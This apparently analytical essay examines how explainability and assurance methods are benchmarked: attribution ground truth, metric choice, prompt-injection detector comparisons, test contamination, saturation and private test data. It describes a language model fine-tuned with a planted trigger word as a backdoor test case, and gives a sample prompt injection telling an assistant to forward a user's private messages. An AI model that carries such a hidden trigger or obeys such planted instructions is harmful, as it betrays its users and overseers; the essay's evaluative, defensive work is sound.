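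Their image tests show how a score can mislead when the model isn't controlled for. They placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and measured the share of importance that each explanation method assigned to the object. For a convolutional network trained on balanced data, the three methods scored between 0.94 and 0.96. When certain objects usually appeared with certain backgrounds, the scores fell to about 0.5. They fell because the network had started to use the background and the heat maps correctly reflected that, not because the methods had become worse.

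### How the scoring rule picks the winner

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images by Robin Hesse and colleagues. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings, a tail and a body, and the combination of parts determines its class. To find how important the wings are, the program removes them and records how much the classifier's output changes. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is a familiar input. Because the ground truth comes from the classifier's behaviour, it remains valid when the classifier makes mistakes.

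The team turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, tested six methods and compared their heat maps with the ground truth using three metrics. Similarity measures the overlap between the two distributions of importance, and a perfect score is 1. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and 0.5 is chance. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch between the two distributions, so lower is better.

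| Method | Similarity | AUC | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME comes last on similarity and first on the other two metrics. All three metrics use the same ground truth, so agreeing on what counts as correct isn't enough to determine a ranking either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's high AUC partly to a preparatory step that divides the image into regions, which separates the bird from the empty background. LIME may therefore score well for finding the bird without identifying which part of it mattered.

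The settings also differed. LIME used 1,500 altered copies of each image and KernelSHAP only 25, so the comparison doesn't show how KernelSHAP would have done with 1,500. A benchmark that fixes the data but not the computing budget compares configurations of methods, which somebody has to choose.

In the test with numerical data, the definition of ground truth decides more than the metric does. The classifier receives three numbers between 0 and 1, each divided into 100 steps. To find the importance of a number, the program lowers it by one step and records the change in the output. For such a small step,

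$$f(x) - f\left(x - \tfrac{1}{100}e_j\right) \approx \frac{1}{100}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

where $e_j$ means that only feature $j$ changes. The right-hand side is the gradient, up to a constant. Gradient duly achieves a similarity of 0.98, while no other method exceeds 0.79.

The size of the step can reverse which input counts as more important. The labels in this test come from a weighted sum that includes $0.5\sin(\pi x_1/2)$ and $0.25\sin(\pi x_2/2)$. Suppose $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.1$. Lowering each by one step makes $x_2$ about 60 times as important as $x_1$, because the $x_1$ curve is flat at its peak. Lowering each to zero, as XAI-Units usually does, makes $x_1$ about 13 times as important as $x_2$. Both calculations measure influence on the output, but the first captures the effect of a small change and the second the contribution of the whole value. Integrated Gradients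 and DeepLIFT were designed to measure the contribution of the whole value, so their scores of about 0.64 don't show that they do it badly.

The ranking of methods also changes with the type of data. RISE, which hides random parts of the input, had the highest similarity on time series but came fourth of six on the silhouettes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no single method can be expected to do best on every task.

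The problem remains when people judge the explanations. Stefanowski describes an online survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for pictures of well-known animals. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned examples, received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. Respondents who had used explanation methods before favoured ProtoPNet more strongly, while those without that experience preferred ACE. People also tended to choose explanations that showed the features they expected, such as an elephant's trunk.

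The survey measured how convincing the explanations were, which can reward a convincing but false explanation when a model has a hidden bias. Stefanowski also reports that some face-recognition models consistently classified people wearing neckties as not smiling. A correct explanation would have to highlight the necktie, which most people would consider a silly reason.

### Methods that examine language models

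Ground truth is harder to obtain for language models, because nobody can build a useful language model by hand. Lee and colleagues instead planted a known behaviour in an existing one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to reply with one fixed token (a word or part of a word) when the prompt contains a particular trigger word, and to answer normally otherwise. An explanation of the fixed reply should give all the importance to the trigger word.

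The model has two versions. The second responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The table shows the score for the importance placed on the trigger word, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
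| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions. This is encouraging, but the gaps in the first column are small compared with the variation between prompts. The size of the scores depends almost entirely on the model. If the first version doesn't respond to the trigger alone, its low scores may be due more to a faulty answer key than to faulty methods.

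Feature ablation deletes one piece of the prompt at a time and measures the effect. This is ideal for a model whose behaviour depends on a single word, but the reasons for a language model's medical advice may be spread over a whole conversation. Success with a trigger word is weak evidence that the method would work in such cases. Shapley value sampling was so slow that Lee and colleagues ran it on only 100 prompts, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

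Attribution is also only a small part of current research. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) classified 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 18% dealt with feature attribution and heat maps, 19% with mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model), and 31% with concept-based explanations. The last group includes sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that researchers then try to name.

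A heat-map benchmark cannot score a sparse autoencoder, and there is no agreed definition of a "concept" to compare its features with. Researchers can instead test how well the features steer a model. If a feature represents politeness, turning it up should make the model more polite, and researchers can compare the result with other ways of making the model polite. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders steered models poorly and did worse than simpler techniques. Researchers can use such a test to compare very different methods without first agreeing on what an explanation is. But it measures only usefulness for steering, and a feature that steers a model poorly could still help an investigator understand it.

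### Foundations before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider these disputes a reason to change the order of research. In their view, the field has invented methods before deciding what they are for. They want researchers to say first what an explanation should achieve and for whom, then which properties it needs, how to test for them, and what people will do with the result. They don't call for a pause in developing methods, and they exempt research on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding.

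One study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). An error rate of about one in eight hardly matters for the 77% figure, but it could change the two 11% figures considerably.

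The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Each described a recent project and could choose several answers to many of the questions. They had checked their explanations as follows:

| How they checked | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Sanity checks | 38.2% | 13 |
| Quantitative metrics | 35.3% | 12 |
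| User studies | 11.8% | 4 |
| No check of faithfulness, or simply assumed it | 23.5% | 8 |

Fifteen of the 34 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and ten because of rigorous research. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Even so, 26 found explanations moderately or significantly helpful.

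With so few people, the share who don't know how to check quality could be anywhere from about 29% to 60%, even if the sample were random. The team admits that people who like explanations may have been more willing to take part. It also claims that practitioners ignore quantitative metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. That is plausible, but the reported answers show only which checks people used, not why, and some may have lacked time or suitable software.

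The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, has the same weakness as the animal survey. An expert can tell when an explanation agrees with medical knowledge, but the model may not have used that knowledge.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability needs foundations first, even though practice came before theory in deep learning and that field did very well. Deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could see whether predictions became more accurate. Explainability has no such measure, so more methods may add to the confusion. The silhouette results support this argument, since a developer could present LIME as the best or the worst of six methods by choosing the metric.

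However, building a benchmark can be foundational work, since its designers have to write down what they consider correct. The dispute over $x_2$ became precise when researchers constructed data with a known suppressor. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want one universal benchmark, because tasks and users differ, and they criticise papers that rely only on synthetic metrics. They propose testing whether a metric predicts how well people perform a particular task with the explanation. If it does, researchers could use it as a cheaper substitute for some user studies. This suggests that a public-data requirement should ask authors to state the intended use and the definition of correctness along with the data. Requiring one particular dataset would favour its designers' definition.

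### The source of the 5% figure

Critics of explainability research often cite figures on how rarely anyone evaluates explanations. Stefanowski writes that a review of 381 papers found that only 5% explicitly focused on a "deeper evaluation" of explanation methods. Stefanowski took the figure from *XAI Systems Evaluation* (Lopes, Silva and colleagues, 2022), which attributes it to Adadi and Berrada's survey, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018).

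The figure is therefore eight years old and predates every benchmark described here. Lopes and colleagues wrote that 5% of the papers had "an explicit focus on the evaluation" of explanation methods, and the later version added the word "deeper". A paper that introduces a method and tests it thoroughly might not have evaluation as its focus, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of papers failed to evaluate their explanations.

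Another figure changed more seriously in the same chain of citations. Lopes and colleagues describe a survey of 62 articles on explainable robots and software agents. Of these, 97% said that explanations serve a user need, but 41% had not evaluated their explanations with users. Stefanowski's summary changes the 41% to "most of them".

Other counts measure different things. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta and colleagues (2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that a third of the papers analysed relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of papers with a human evaluation at 0.7%. That study looked for human evaluations only in the 237 papers whose keywords mentioned people, found them in 54%, and divided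 that number by the whole literature, which the percentages imply is about 18,000 papers. The 0.7% is a minimum because the count misses any user study in a paper without those keywords.

The third that relied on anecdotes is the most relevant figure here because it covers new methods and all kinds of evaluation. It suggests that by 2022 most authors tested their methods in some way. Their results may still be impossible to compare if each team chose its own data and metrics.

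### Prompt-injection detectors and missing false-alarm rates

Prompt injection detectors should be easier to compare than explanations, because each test item has a fairly clear answer. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a line in an email telling an assistant to forward the user's private messages. A detector scores each text and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. It is an assurance method in that it produces evidence about whether an input is safe to process.

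*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) compares a detector called Gate with published results for its competitors on 16 public datasets containing 12,111 texts. Both authors work for Gate's vendor, Constellation Network. By their count, Gate comes first on eight of the 15 datasets that have comparable results.

The main obstacle was that competitors had published different metrics. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are justified. The F1 score combines the two:

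$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector flags. A vendor can increase recall by lowering the detector's threshold, but the false-positive rate then tends to rise. A recall figure is therefore nearly meaningless without a false-positive rate. On AdvBench, which contains only attacks, a detector that flags every text would have 100% recall.

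F1 is harder to exploit, but it depends on how common attacks are in the data. If a share $p$ of the texts are attacks, a detector that flags every text has a precision of $p$, a recall of 1 and an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. Attacks make up about 73% of this collection, so that detector would score 84.4%. Gate's 97.4% is much better, but the gap is only 13 points, less than a reader might expect from the score alone.

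Competitors published F1 and recall most often and the false-positive rate least often. Goehausen and Sousa therefore could not tell whether a competitor with higher recall was better at recognising attacks or just raised alarms more readily. Where a competitor had published a false-positive rate, they adjusted Gate's threshold so that its false-positive rate matched.

On BIPIA, a set of 125 texts, Gate's ranking depends on how its threshold is chosen. With the threshold that Gate uses for all datasets, its F1 is 80.2%, compared with 88.0% for the best competitor. With a threshold chosen for BIPIA, its F1 rises to 91.9%, the highest of the methods compared, with no false alarms. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they chose this threshold on the same texts they used for scoring, which inflates Gate's score. A customer would have to set the threshold before seeing the attacks.

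Missing metrics also changed which competitors Gate was compared with. On the deepset dataset, Gate's F1 is 2.8 percentage points above that of the best competitor. At equal false-positive rates, its lead is 30.2 points, but over Vigil, a much weaker detector. For competitors other than Lakera Guard, the best-documented commercial one, the paper shows a matched comparison only when the new threshold improves Gate's score. Those rows alone therefore give too favourable an impression of Gate.

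For three datasets, Lakera's F1 was available but its false-positive rate was not, so Goehausen and Sousa assumed a rate of 1% when setting Gate's threshold. Gate leads by 30.2 points on one of these datasets, but the published numbers are not enough to tell whether the two detectors had the same false-positive rate. Goehausen and Sousa clearly mark the rows for these datasets and say they did not rerun the competing detectors. The published scores came from other selections and versions of the data, so even datasets with the same name were not fully shared.

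Training was unequal too. Goehausen and Sousa trained Gate on four-fifths of the combined collection and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until they had tested it on every text. Gate had therefore usually learned from other examples in the same dataset, and its competitors may or may not have done so. When they left whole datasets out of training, Gate's performance on one of them, ILION-Bench, fell well below the average. They add that the language models underlying such detectors were probably trained on many of the public texts.

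A fair comparison would run every detector on the same version of each dataset and publish the raw score for each text, not just whether it crossed the alarm threshold. Readers could then calculate recall at whatever false-positive rate they can tolerate, and a bank and a chat service could reach different conclusions from the same data. Fairness tools should be compared the same way, because a tool that reports bias whenever two groups' error rates differ by two percentage points will flag more biased models than one with a five-point threshold, but it will also flag more fair ones.

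## Whether publishing a test spoils it and secrecy protects it

A fair comparison of prompt-injection detectors would run all of them on the same public texts, but any vendor could then train its detector on those texts. Whether this is a good reason to keep test items closed depends on how the test would lose its value. There are three ways:

- contamination, where the thing under test has learned from the test items or from close copies of them
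- tuning, where its designers have adjusted it to the test, or have tried many versions and kept the one with the best score
- saturation, where the best systems score so alike that the test can no longer tell them apart

Hiding the items protects a test well against contamination and less well against tuning, but not against saturation.

### What each kind of method can learn

A formula for feature attribution has no memory of earlier images. Integrated Gradients, for example, gives feature $i$ the importance

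$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $x$ is the image and $x'$ is the baseline. Nothing else enters the calculation. If the tetromino images had been online for ten years, the formula would still return the same heat maps as on the day the program drew them. LIME and KernelSHAP do fit a small model, but they fit a new one for each image and then discard it.

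Contamination can still enter through the classifier that the method explains. A classifier trained on the test images may recognise one of them by an incidental speck, and the correct heat map would then highlight the speck instead of the shape. Clark and colleagues avoid this by training the classifiers themselves and keeping the test images out of the training data. A team that downloads a trained classifier can be less sure that the test images were left out.

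Designers can also tune a fixed formula by choosing the baseline, the number of samples and any smoothing of the map. Some of the gain from tuning is luck. If a designer tries 50 equally good settings whose measured scores differ only by independent random errors, the best score will on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high. If importance mass accuracy varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, luck adds an average of only 0.01 to the best score on a test of 2,000 images, compared with 0.06 on a test of 50.

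Tuning a method's settings to the kind of image in a benchmark can raise its score much more than tuning them to the particular test images. A designer who knows that the right answer is always a block of adjacent pixels can smooth the heat maps, which may raise the score on any batch of tetrominoes. The designer can learn this from the published recipe or the training images, without seeing the test images. Keeping the test images secret therefore protects an attribution benchmark mainly against the smaller danger of tuning to those particular images.

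If a vendor trains a detector on the attacks in a published test, the detector may learn to recognise those attacks but miss slightly different ones. Explanation methods with trained parts, such as sparse autoencoders, have a similar weakness.

Publishing a test is most likely to spoil it for auditing tools built on language models. Suppose a regulator plants biases in credit models and later publishes the models with a description of each bias. The toolmaker may never use this material, but the company that supplies the language model may have collected it from the web as training data. The tool could then name a planted bias without having detected it in the credit model, and the toolmaker might not know.

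| Method | How test items can get in | What designers can tune |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution formula | Only through the model it explains | Baseline, sampling, smoothing |
| Trained detector | Through its training data | Threshold, training settings |
| Auditing tool built on a language model | Through the language model's training data and any further training by the toolmaker | Prompts, worked examples, choice of language model |

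### How much leaked items raise a score

The measurements of contamination described here are all of language models, so they apply most directly to auditing tools built on them.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text into which they had deliberately mixed up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters. The test set has 5,000 competition problems, and a model must write out a solution rather than pick one from a list. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as well as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies.

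The team then made two new versions of the problems, one with different wording but the same numbers, and the other with the same wording but different numbers. Accuracy fell to almost zero on both, however many copies of the originals a model had been trained on. The models had memorised the solutions without learning how to solve the problems.

A hundred copies is a large amount of contamination. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, and each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A hundred copies would therefore make up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so a few stray copies of a test would be a far smaller share.

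Schaeffer and colleagues did find an effect from a single copy, but in a more sensitive measure than the share of correct answers. A model's loss on the reference solutions is low when it gives each next token a high probability. They fitted the loss $L$ to the computing power $C$ spent on training:

$$L = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Without a leak it was 3.594, equivalent to choosing each token from 36 equally likely ones. With 316 copies of the test in the training data it was 0.035, which is close to certainty. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594, which by this measure is lower than any amount of clean training could reach.

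That conclusion extrapolates a curve fitted to five small models to infinity, and the team trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the conclusion may conflict with earlier work that described verbatim memorisation after one exposure as an illusion. The lower loss did not produce more correct answers.

Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of a leak. So did sampling tokens more randomly, which cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40 and those of lightly contaminated ones by a factor of about two. Long solutions were harder to recite than short ones. If auditing tools behave the same way, a tool that only has to answer "biased" or "fair" is easier to contaminate than one that has to write a detailed report.

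The small models could solve almost no MATH problems honestly, so the experiment doesn't show how much a leak adds to the score of a capable model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. The researchers trained three versions of it further and averaged their scores over six benchmarks:

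| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

The leak raised the average by 10.8 percentage points, more than half of what the model gained from 80 times as much clean data. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, but on AMC, another competition, it didn't change. Subtracting a standard amount therefore can't correct a contaminated score.

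Leaks also seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models.

The rewording test could work for assurance methods too. A curator could plant the same kind of bias against a different group, or rewrite an attack while keeping its aim, and compare a tool's results on the old and new versions. A large drop in performance on the new versions would suggest memorisation, as long as they are no harder. The curator can do this even after publishing the original items.

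Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a widely used open-source scoring program gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, and they worked with its developers to correct it. They could find the fault because both the solutions and the program were open.

### The best of 27 versions

Tuning can distort results even when a test has no fixed questions to leak. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask their own questions and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Singh and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) how a company could still improve its position. According to Trask and colleagues, one leading AI company tested 27 private variants of a model there and then published the top scorer.

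Reporting only the best of 27 variants would raise the reported score through luck alone. If the variants were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the best score would on average be two standard errors too high, which is at about the upper edge of the usual 95% margin of error. The variants probably did differ in quality, and choosing a better one is legitimate, but readers who see only the winning score can't tell how much of it is quality and how much is luck.

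Keeping questions secret would not have solved this problem. Instead, the company could have published all 27 scores, or the organisers could have tested the winner again with new votes and published only the second result. The same applies to a platform such as EXACT, which tests attribution methods on hidden images. A developer who can upload 27 versions and show only the best one still benefits from luck without seeing any test images, so the platform should limit attempts or display all of them.

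### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models and presented the work at ICML. For each benchmark they took the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, and compared the gap with its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

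The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the random error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated when $S$ is at least 0.7 and very highly saturated when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were at least highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

The result depends heavily on $n_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of items. The usual formula would use the actual number, $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues use $\sqrt{n}$ by default, because otherwise a few very large benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and look almost unsaturated.

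Take a benchmark with 10,000 items on which the best model scores 0.95 and the fifth-best 0.93. The default effective size is 100, so

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0475 + 0.0651}{100}} \approx 0.034, \qquad R \approx 0.60, \qquad S \approx 0.70$$

and the benchmark just counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.0034, $R$ is 5.96 and $S$ is practically zero. The better model gave 200 more correct answers than the other, which is far too many to be luck.

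This also happens with real benchmarks. On Math-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. With an effective size of 500 instead of 22, it would be 0.14, which Akhtar and colleagues would call low. When they recalculated the index for all 60 benchmarks using the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less. The study is therefore better evidence of the benchmarks' relative saturation than of how many are saturated.

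One argument for using fewer than $n$ items is that leaderboard scores can also differ because of prompts and scoring procedures, so sampling error alone understates the uncertainty. But the square root does not estimate that additional uncertainty. The formula also ignores that all models answered the same items, which usually makes a comparison more precise.

Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a state in which the best models are indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. But they use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model always reaches it. LiveBench has a saturation index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, a result they describe as stagnation. They also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, since a larger $n$ reduces the standard error, which lowers the index.

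### Why four private benchmarks are too few

Of the 60 benchmarks, 56 were public and four private. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the two groups, so they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster and advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone. The advice is sensible, but four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy has no effect.

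Consider the best possible result for secrecy, in which none of the four private benchmarks was highly saturated. If secrecy made no difference, the probability of this happening by chance would be

$$\frac{\binom{31}{4}}{\binom{60}{4}} \approx 0.065$$

because 31 of the 60 benchmarks were not highly saturated. Even this result would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the index values themselves uses more of the information, but not enough to solve the problem. If they vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.35, for example, the average for private benchmarks would have to be about 0.35 lower to stand out. The average for all benchmarks is only a little above 0.5, so secrecy could reduce saturation by half and the study would probably miss it.

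Benchmark makers choose whether to keep their items private. They may be more likely to do so when they expect companies to target the test or when the items were expensive to write, and private benchmarks may also differ from public ones in difficulty. A developer can still have access to a benchmark labelled private, as OpenAI did to most of FrontierMath. A better study would randomly split each new benchmark's items into a public half and a hidden half, and track the scores on both for several years.

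### Why saturation is not evidence of contamination

Models can all get top scores on a test because they have become good at the task. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions from November 2023, had "remarkable staying power" before it became clearly saturated. Epoch AI argues that easily graded, text-only questions that experts can answer within hours no longer challenge the best models. If so, keeping the questions secret would not have kept the test useful for much longer.

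LiveBench has one of the highest saturation indices in the study, even though its makers update it regularly to limit contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found more saturation among the 40 benchmarks with documented faults, which include contamination. But those benchmarks were on average 51.5 months old, compared with 30.9 months for the others, so age could explain the difference.

Contamination can even lower the index and make the benchmark look much healthier. Suppose the five best models score between 0.80 and 0.81 on 1,000 items, which gives an index of 0.99. If the company behind the best model then trains it on the test and its score rises to 0.90, the index falls to 0.28.

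A saturated test can also remain useful for assurance and explainability methods, because a buyer can use it to screen out bad methods even if all the good ones pass. The XAI-Units test of meaningful zeros, for example, can't rank the four methods that passed it without error, but it still shows that Input × Gradient is unsuitable for such data.

### Whether rankings outlast scores

If every system's score on a public test is too high by a similar amount, their ranking will still be right. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that this is why benchmarks worked so well for so long. Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them online and used them thousands of times. Rankings often carried over from one dataset to another,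 although scores did not, even when the datasets were similar.

The classic evidence is a re-test of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that dominated image-recognition research in the 2010s. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Sanmi Koyejo, who also co-authored the contamination and saturation studies, recounts in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test set, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

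A model that scored one point higher than another on the old images usually led by more than one point on the new ones. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, that lead would have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that repeated use of the old test had not caused the fall in accuracy.

Mania, Miller and colleagues suggest in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the old test lasted partly because many of the models researchers try are similar to one another. A hundred models that make nearly the same mistakes give researchers far fewer chances of a lucky score than a hundred unrelated ones.

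Hardt also describes a more demanding check, in which researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Because the designs were trained as well as tested on new images, memorised ImageNet photographs could not have determined the order.

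In his book of the same title (2026), Hardt still claims that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, but warns that language models are harder to compare. Every model in the ImageNet contests learned from the same training set. Language models learn from different collections of web text, some of which contain more material that resembles the test. As the essay puts it, a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test". Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), summarises his current view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

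The experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how contamination can reverse a ranking. On Minerva, one of the six benchmarks, the version trained on leaked items scored 44.5%, while the version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%, although the clean version was better on average. Inflated scores preserve a ranking only when the inflation is about equal for all the models compared.

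Hardt's remedy is to train every model further on the same task material before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. An organiser could do this with trained detectors if vendors agreed to the retraining. For attribution formulas, it would mean giving every developer the same practice images and number of tuning attempts. This is harder with commercial auditing tools, because the organiser often cannot retrain the language model inside them.

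Saturation can also make rankings unreliable. If two models would answer 95% and 93% of all possible items correctly, the worse one would score higher on a 100-item test about a quarter of the time. On a 10,000-item test, this would almost never happen.

Rankings that combine many tasks have a further weakness, which Hardt traces to the theory of voting. Adding weak competitors can change which method comes first. Suppose method A beats method B on two datasets and loses to B on a third, so A has the better average rank. If two weak methods join and come last on the first two datasets but finish between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's are 2, 2 and 1. B now has the better average, although neither method has changed.

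Rankings of attribution methods may be less stable than the ImageNet results suggest. In the silhouette tests, the order changed with the metric and the type of data, and neither publication nor reuse caused the changes. The closest equivalent of the ImageNet re-test would be to draw a new batch of images from the same generator, keep the classifier and the metric, and run the methods again. This would take little work with the tetromino program and would show whether developers had tuned their methods to the published batch.

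For assurance methods, a correct ranking is often not enough. Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to see which system is better, and as a certificate that a system is good enough. Developers mostly need the compass and may waste a round of training if it is wrong, whereas a regulator needs the certificate, and other people bear the consequences of an error in it. A fairness tool might be the best of ten on a public test and detect 95% of the planted biases there, but only 60% of biases it has never seen. A bank could still use the ranking to choose the right tool, but the regulator would have no reliable figure for how many unfair credit models the tool will miss.

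## How methods are tested on data that cannot be released

To find out how many unfair credit models a fairness tool misses, a regulator would ideally run it on real credit models and real applicants' records. Banks cannot simply publish those records. People who test methods in lending or medicine therefore often cannot make their test data public, and they need an arrangement that lets outsiders check at least part of the work without receiving the data.

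### Why data holders restrict access

Hospitals restrict records mainly to protect patients, and removing names is often not enough. Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* that someone could reconstruct a patient's face from an MRI scan of the head. Some images also have patient details burnt into the picture, and a person may have to check that software has removed them all. MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, is open only to researchers approved by the medical data archive PhysioNet.

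Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, hospitals cannot freely share patient data with other institutions. According to Sourlos and colleagues, researchers also may not ask participants to state their race unless race is the main subject of the study. When race is not recorded, even researchers with access to the data cannot compare error rates by race. Contracts can be just as restrictive, as Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI over the FrontierMath problems shows. Researchers who get round such limits, for instance by scraping, risk claims for breach of copyright or contract, according to *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

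Companies also keep data private because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Google has trained image classifiers on JFT-300M, an internal collection of about 300 million images that it has never released. Outsiders therefore cannot check an explanation of such a classifier against the images it was trained on.

Some test data cannot be released because its content is dangerous. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. MLCommons has published 1,200 of the prompts as a demonstration set. The unpublished prompts include requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks. MLCommons also holds back reserve sets so that it can rotate the prompts (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

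There are several ways to run a test on such data, and each leaves something that outsiders cannot check.

| Arrangement | Who can rerun the test | Who can inspect the items | What others must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated access | Any approved user | Any approved user | That users keep to the agreement |
| Answers kept on a server | Anyone the platform admits | Users who download the questions, but without the answers | The answer key and the scoring |
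| Synthetic or public stand-in | Anyone | Anyone, but only the stand-in | That the results carry over to the real data |
| Federated testing | Each data holder, on its own records | Each data holder | The quality of the records and labels, and that each site ran the test correctly |
| Release meant to resist training | Anyone with a compatible model | The publisher; others see only samples | That the encoded items work like the originals and stay unreadable |
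| Secure enclave | The two parties, if both agree | The owner of the items | The hardware, any code that nobody inspected, and the quality of the items |

### Gated access under a data-use agreement

Under a data-use agreement, approved researchers receive the actual records. For MIMIC-CXR, they must promise not to identify patients or share the records. This is the closest substitute for open data, because a second approved team can rerun a whole test of explanations, look at individual X-rays and find wrong labels. The first team can publish its code, its scores and the identification numbers of the images it used. It has to be more careful about publishing heat maps, because a heat map laid over an X-ray includes the X-ray itself.

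The ban on sharing records also limits which methods researchers can test. Many auditing tools depend on a language model that runs on another company's servers, so using them would send patients' records to that company. The researchers would need either permission for the transfer or a model that runs on their own computers.

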